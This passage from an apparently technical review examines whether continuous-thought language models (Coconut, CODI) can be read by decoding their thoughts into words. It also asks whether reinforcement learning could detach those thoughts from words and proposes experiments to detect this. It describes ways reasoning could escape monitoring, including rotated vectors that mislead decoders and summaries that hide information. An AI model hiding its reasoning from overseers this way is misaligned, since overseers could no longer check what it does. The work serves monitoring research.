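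Zhang and colleagues found a similar result when they swapped thoughts between questions. They tested four models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and compared the effect with that of swapping written traces.

| Model | Written traces, own → swapped | Coconut thoughts, own → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
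| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders. They probably were for these MMLU questions, but the models had learned to produce thoughts on logic puzzles, not on MMLU. The experiment therefore shows that thoughts can be placeholders on an unfamiliar task, but not that they are placeholders on arithmetic, where removing them reduces accuracy.

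Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one continuous thought at a time to zero. In several of their models, this changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers, and sometimes more, on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, but mostly under 10% on a set of common-sense questions. Some thoughts mattered much more than others. A thought also often skipped the next thought and influenced a later one, whereas each step in a written trace mainly affected the step after it. Decoded words may therefore look like an ordered derivation even when the model didn't work through them in that order.

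*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) mixed random noise into Coconut's continuous thoughts. With up to 20% noise, the most common of five answers stayed the same for 76% of GSM8K problems. This suggests that the exact vector often doesn't matter. It doesn't show that the content is irrelevant, because a robust encoding of a number such as "36" should also survive some noise.

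None of these disturbances targets a particular decoded number, but Liang and Pan came closer with two-step problems in their repeated calculation. When they blocked the answer position from drawing on the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Restoring access to just one of the first four thoughts recovered most of the accuracy. They also replaced internal states with those from another problem that had a different intermediate result but the same final input. When they did this at the marker before the thoughts or at the first two thoughts, the model often switched to the other problem's answer. The intermediate result therefore does affect the answer in this small model.

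The same experiments show that decoding alone can mislead, because an intermediate result can be readable in a thought where restoring the correct states does not repair the answer. The result was readable in all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. But when the researchers altered an input and then restored the correct states at a single thought, this repaired many of the answers at the first two thoughts and none at the later ones.

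A model may also use its thoughts without gaining much from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts, so that all three modes benefited from the same training text. On arithmetic, continuous thoughts ranged from 2.4 percentage points worse than answering directly to 5.9 points better. Written reasoning beat them by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that models use the decoded results in some short calculations, but not that they generally rely on readable thoughts.

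### Whether the words exhaust the thoughts

Shen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether decoding loses anything. They turned CODI's decoded thoughts into text, such as "20, 7, 27", and trained GPT-2 to write this text before its answers. The trained model scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when the text also included the arithmetic signs, compared with 43.7% for CODI. They conclude that CODI learns more than its decoded results express.

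The gap could also come from the training. CODI was trained to write full equations, while the comparison models were trained only on the abbreviated versions. A cleaner test would take a trained CODI model, replace each thought with the embedding of its top word, and retrain the model somewhat on the new inputs. Any remaining loss of accuracy would suggest that the vectors had carried useful information that the words did not.

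The projections also give reason for doubt. For a typical problem, the top ten tokens accounted for at least 90% of the probability in three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four models. In CODI on Llama, it took about 5,000 tokens to reach the same share. A researcher who inspects a ten-word list may therefore see only a small part of even the verbal content. Many thoughts also decode to something unhelpful, like the one that gave "whereas" in Carmen's problem. Shen and colleagues suggest that such thoughts are placeholders or intermediate stages of a calculation, but a projection can't be used to tell which.

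In most of the successful decoding tests, researchers looked for numbers from a known or easily checked calculation. A thought that decodes to 30 could also carry other information, as Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries did when they accurately described an applicant while hiding the applicant's nationality in the text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may depend on Coconut and CODI having learned from written solutions, and that models with a weaker connection to natural language could be harder to decode. Even before reinforcement learning, decoded words are therefore better treated as partial evidence of what a thought contains.

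## Whether further reinforcement learning detaches continuous thoughts from words

Suppose a Coconut or CODI model solves the baker's problem and one of its thoughts decodes to "36". Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning and reward only the final answer. If "36" gradually disappears from the decoded thoughts while the model keeps answering 16, training may have detached the thought from the word. Researchers could test for this by measuring token alignment at checkpoints during training. They would also need to check that the model still uses its thoughts, because the decoded words could also disappear if the model stopped using those thoughts to reach its answer.

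Coconut's final stage already trains the model on answers alone. Afterwards, the model's thoughts often still decode to sensible numbers, so a short period without written steps doesn't destroy the link to words. But reinforcement learning can last much longer, and it can reward the model for trying out new thoughts.

### Why vectors might drift faster than text

A written trace has to use tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so if a model starts writing "lantern" for the running total, a reader can still recognize the word and compare its uses. A continuous thought is a vector that can move by any amount in any direction, so its meaning could change over thousands of training updates without an odd word appearing.

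For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with "36" at (1, 0) and "20" at (0, 1), and a thought is exactly (1, 0). A later part of the model computes the dot product of the thought and the weights (1, 0), and the result, 1, signals that the total is 36. If training rotates both the thought and the weights by 60 degrees, each becomes about (0.5, 0.87). Their dot product is still 1, but the thought is now closer to the embedding of "20" than to that of "36".

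| Rotation of thought and weights | Signal the model reads | Similarity to "36" | Similarity to "20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 degrees | 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model gives the same answer and earns the same reward in every row. A researcher who decoded the rotated thought would conclude that the model was working with 20.

A KL penalty on the answer wouldn't prevent continuous thoughts from detaching from words, because the detachment doesn't change the answer's probabilities. The penalty protects the wording of written traces only because it covers the trace as well as the answer.

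The rotation could also happen gradually. If the thought turns by 10 degrees and the weights stay fixed, the signal falls only to about 0.98. The weights can then adjust to the new direction before the thought turns again. Six such steps add up to 60 degrees. The agents in the translation game adjusted to each other in a similar way when "punk" came to mean "child".

But a reward for answers doesn't push the thought to keep turning in one direction. Without such a push, random changes would partly cancel, and the thought might not move far. Like Theorem 1, the example shows that the reward permits such a change, but not that training is likely to produce it.

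### What could keep thoughts close to words

In Coconut and CODI, the weights that read thoughts also read ordinary text. After the 60-degree rotation, they would respond to the word "36" with a signal of only 0.5 and to "20" with 0.87, so the model would confuse the numbers in its questions. Training would tend to reverse such a change because it would lower the reward. Having many uses protects a word in a similar way.

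The protection is incomplete, because real models have hundreds of dimensions and ordinary words may make little use of some of them. Suppose the example had a third dimension, with "36" at (1, 0, 0) and "20" at (0, 1, 0). Weights of (1, 0, 1) would still give 1 for "36" and 0 for "20", so the model would read the text as well as before. But they would also give 1 for a thought at (0, 0, 1), which has no similarity to either word. Coconut-type models also often put special markers around their thoughts, which could help them learn to treat those positions differently.

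Reinforcement learning may also change the model too little to detach its continuous thoughts from words. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model on its own attempts tends to keep it near its starting point, although they studied written outputs, not continuous thoughts.

Developers could help keep continuous thoughts connected to words by retaining a distillation loss during reinforcement learning. CODI's loss would do this only weakly because it compares internal states only at the colon before the answer. SIM-CoT's loss is more direct because it trains a second model to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thoughts. Developers should freeze that second model during reinforcement learning, since it could otherwise adapt to the thoughts as they move away from words.

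### Training Coconut-type models with rewards

Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to continuous thoughts in practice. When a model reasons in words, its attempts at a question differ because each token is sampled at random. In Coconut, the question and the weights completely determine the thoughts, so every attempt contains the same ones. A policy gradient also needs a probability for each choice it reinforces, and continuous thoughts don't have probabilities.

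Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, used DeepSeek's algorithm but left the continuous thoughts out of the loss, so the reward affected them only through the text that followed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, also calculated the loss only on text, in a model that can switch between words and continuous thoughts.

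*Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) added Gaussian noise to each thought. This gives every noisy version a probability, which is higher the closer it is to the original. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) used dropout, randomly switching off each internal unit with a probability of 10%. The selection of units stayed the same throughout an attempt but changed between attempts, so different attempts had different thoughts.

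| Experiment | Noise on thoughts | Accuracy before → after | Decoding before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özeren and Assenmacher, 1.5B model | None | 29.9% → 24.1%, best of four attempts | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues, 8B model | None | 70.0% → 72.6% | A few examples, no comparison |
| Zheng and Lee, Coconut on a 1B model | Gaussian | 41.7% → 45.5% | None reported |
| Zheng and Lee, their own method | Gaussian, with a learned spread | 45.8% → 47.7% | Examples, with coherence rewarded |
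| Jung, 1.5B model | Dropout | 27.3% → 29.0% | None reported |

The rows aren't comparable because the benchmarks differ. Yang and colleagues used competition mathematics, Zheng and Lee averaged four sets of arithmetic problems, and the others used GSM8K. The figures for Yang and colleagues come from the run they analysed in detail, and their best run reached 79.3%.

None of these studies tracked token alignment across checkpoints, so none of them answers the question directly.

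Zheng and Lee's experiment with Coconut comes closest to the scenario at the start of this section. When a noisy thought leads to a correct answer, the update moves the model's usual thought toward it, so the reward acts directly on the vectors. They also left out the KL penalty to give the model more freedom to find new thoughts. Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points, but they don't report whether the thoughts still decoded to the same numbers. They published their code, so repeating this run and decoding its checkpoints would be an easy first test.

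### When the reward favours coherent thoughts

For their own method, Zheng and Lee trained a second language model to translate each pair of thoughts into an equation. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned a bonus of up to 10% if the result of each decoded equation appeared in a later equation or the final answer. Thoughts that decode to 3 × 12 = 36 and then 36 − 20 = 16 would earn the full bonus, because the second step uses 36 and the answer is 16.

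In Zheng and Lee's examples, the thoughts decode to more consistent steps after further reinforcement learning and cover a wider range of valid solutions. The reward included a bonus for consistency, so these examples are weak evidence of what would happen without it. They also trained a version without the bonus, which was less accurate, but they don't show what its thoughts decoded to.

Before reinforcement learning began, the coherence of thoughts averaged 0.26 in correct attempts and −0.33 in wrong ones, on a scale where zero is the average for a group of attempts. Training on answers alone should therefore reinforce coherent thoughts at first, just as it reinforces any wording that accompanies success. This is some evidence against early detachment, but it doesn't rule out detachment later if the model finds thoughts that work equally well but decode badly. The measure also relies on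 a separately trained translator, so a thought could score well without resembling the embedding of any word.

Anchoring thoughts to written steps may make reinforcement learning less effective. In Zheng and Lee's experiments, SIM-CoT did not benefit reliably from reinforcement learning, although plain Coconut did. They suggest that SIM-CoT's closer supervision left too little room for exploration. When they first trained a model with Coconut and then applied SIM-CoT, reinforcement learning raised its average accuracy from 46.0% to 47.1%. The effect may therefore depend on how developers combine the methods.

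### When the reward barely touches the thoughts

The abstract by Yang and colleagues describes gradients passing through the continuous thoughts, but their limitations section explains that gradients flowed only through the text. The earlier imitation training had mainly determined what the thoughts contained, and reinforcement learning changed when the model used them. Where the model had learned to open a block of thoughts, the probability that it wrote the opening marker fell from 0.85 to 0.48. When training continued past about 1,200 steps, the number of blocks per problem eventually rose from about one to about 13 without producing more correct answers.

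Yang and colleagues also projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary. The top token was always the marker that closes the block. On a trigonometry problem, other candidates for the first thought included "inverse", "arc" and "angle", which fit the topic but don't form a reasoning step.

To test whether the continuous thoughts mattered, they altered the vectors on problems the model had solved using them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when they replaced the thoughts with zeros, to 81% when they skipped them, and to 90% when they substituted random vectors of the same length. They conclude that the model relies on the specific content of its thoughts. The random-vector result suggests otherwise, because those vectors contain no information about the problem and the model still answered most problems correctly. The sample may also have been as small as 21 problems, since the three rates match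 7, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 21. If a model works nearly as well with random vectors, an overseer would learn little about its reasoning from a loss of token alignment.

Özeren and Assenmacher tried to act on the thoughts more directly. They trained a small predictor to estimate from each thought whether the answer would be correct, then adjusted the language model to raise these estimates. With the predictor frozen, the estimates rose steadily but accuracy did not, so optimization had evidently changed the thoughts without improving the reasoning. This could easily have weakened the thoughts' link to words, but they didn't decode the thoughts and note that interpreting such changes would require further study.

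Jung's method does pass gradients through the thoughts. Its KL penalty covers only the answer tokens, so it would permit the rotation described earlier. The experiment's main weakness is the starting model. The original Qwen model solved 62.5% of GSM8K problems, but only 27.3% after Coconut training, and Jung's method recovered less than two percentage points of this loss. Findings about the thoughts of such a weak reasoner may not apply to a model that reasons well with them.

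### Designs that mix words and vectors

Models that feed back a weighted average of word embeddings, as Soft Thinking does, still seem to be limited by a fixed vocabulary, but some kinds of noise can remove that limit. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings so that such averages can be trained with reinforcement learning. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) points out that Gaussian noise will almost certainly turn an average of a few words into a vector that no average of a few words could produce. Its method instead randomizes the weights given to the words, so the result is still a mixture of words. Those words could still acquire new meanings, as they can in written text.

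According to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), after training, the models in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* performed best when they wrote ordinary tokens, so their ability to reason in words survived reinforcement learning on noisy mixtures. This is encouraging, but those models already reasoned in words before that training and had never been trained with Coconut or CODI.

*Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model that still writes tokens but gradually blends information from the hidden state into their embeddings. It reports that the tokens remained readable without training on example traces, though some outputs mixed languages. The tokens don't show what the hidden-state information contributes, so their readability doesn't establish that the vectors decode to words.

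Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, describes reports that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a model runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist called one such report "confused" and said the company is committed to an interpretable chain of thought. Neither the reported use of repeated layers nor this commitment shows whether Astra's internal states can be decoded into words.

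### An experiment that would test for detachment

Researchers could start with small Coconut and CODI models whose continuous thoughts decode to the right numbers and whose accuracy falls when the thoughts are missing. They would then train several copies of each model in different ways, repeating every condition with several random seeds.

| Further training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
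| Reward for answers, noise on thoughts | Whether token alignment falls |
| Same, with rewards shuffled among attempts | How much drift comes from noise and random updates |
| Imitation of correct answers without written steps | Whether any answer-only training has the same effect |
| Reward for answers, plus a loss tying thoughts to written steps | Whether an anchor works, and what it costs in accuracy |
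| Reward for answers, with written traces instead of thoughts | Whether vectors drift faster than text |

The researchers would decode the thoughts at regular checkpoints and look for the correct intermediate results. They should use two decoders, one trained at the start and then frozen, and one retrained at each checkpoint. In the rotation example, the frozen decoder would fail but the retrained one would recover 36 from its new direction. The researchers would also remove the thoughts to test whether the model still needed them.

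| Frozen decoder | Retrained decoder | Accuracy without thoughts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Falls | The link to words has held |
| Fails | Works | Falls | The same content has moved to new directions |
| Fails | Fails | Falls | The model uses something that neither decoder can find |
| Either | Either | Stays the same | The model doesn't need its thoughts |

A decoder could succeed by finding a copy of the number that the model doesn't use, so the researchers should also edit the thoughts. If they change the part that decodes to 36 so that it decodes to 32, a model that relies on it should answer 12 instead of 16.

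Comparing drift in continuous thoughts with drift in text requires a measure that works for both. One option is to have a frozen copy of the starting model answer problems using a trained model's continuous thoughts or written trace. If the copy's accuracy falls faster with thoughts than with text, and the models trained with each have improved by similar amounts, then the thoughts have drifted faster. The problems should include some that the starting model almost never solves, because Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour.

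Researchers should keep the number of continuous thoughts fixed in the first runs. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to stop producing thoughts, but a model that learned to combine two steps in one thought would be harder to compare with its earlier versions. Researchers could also vary how much ordinary text the model reads and writes during training. If shared weights keep thoughts close to words, more text should slow the drift.
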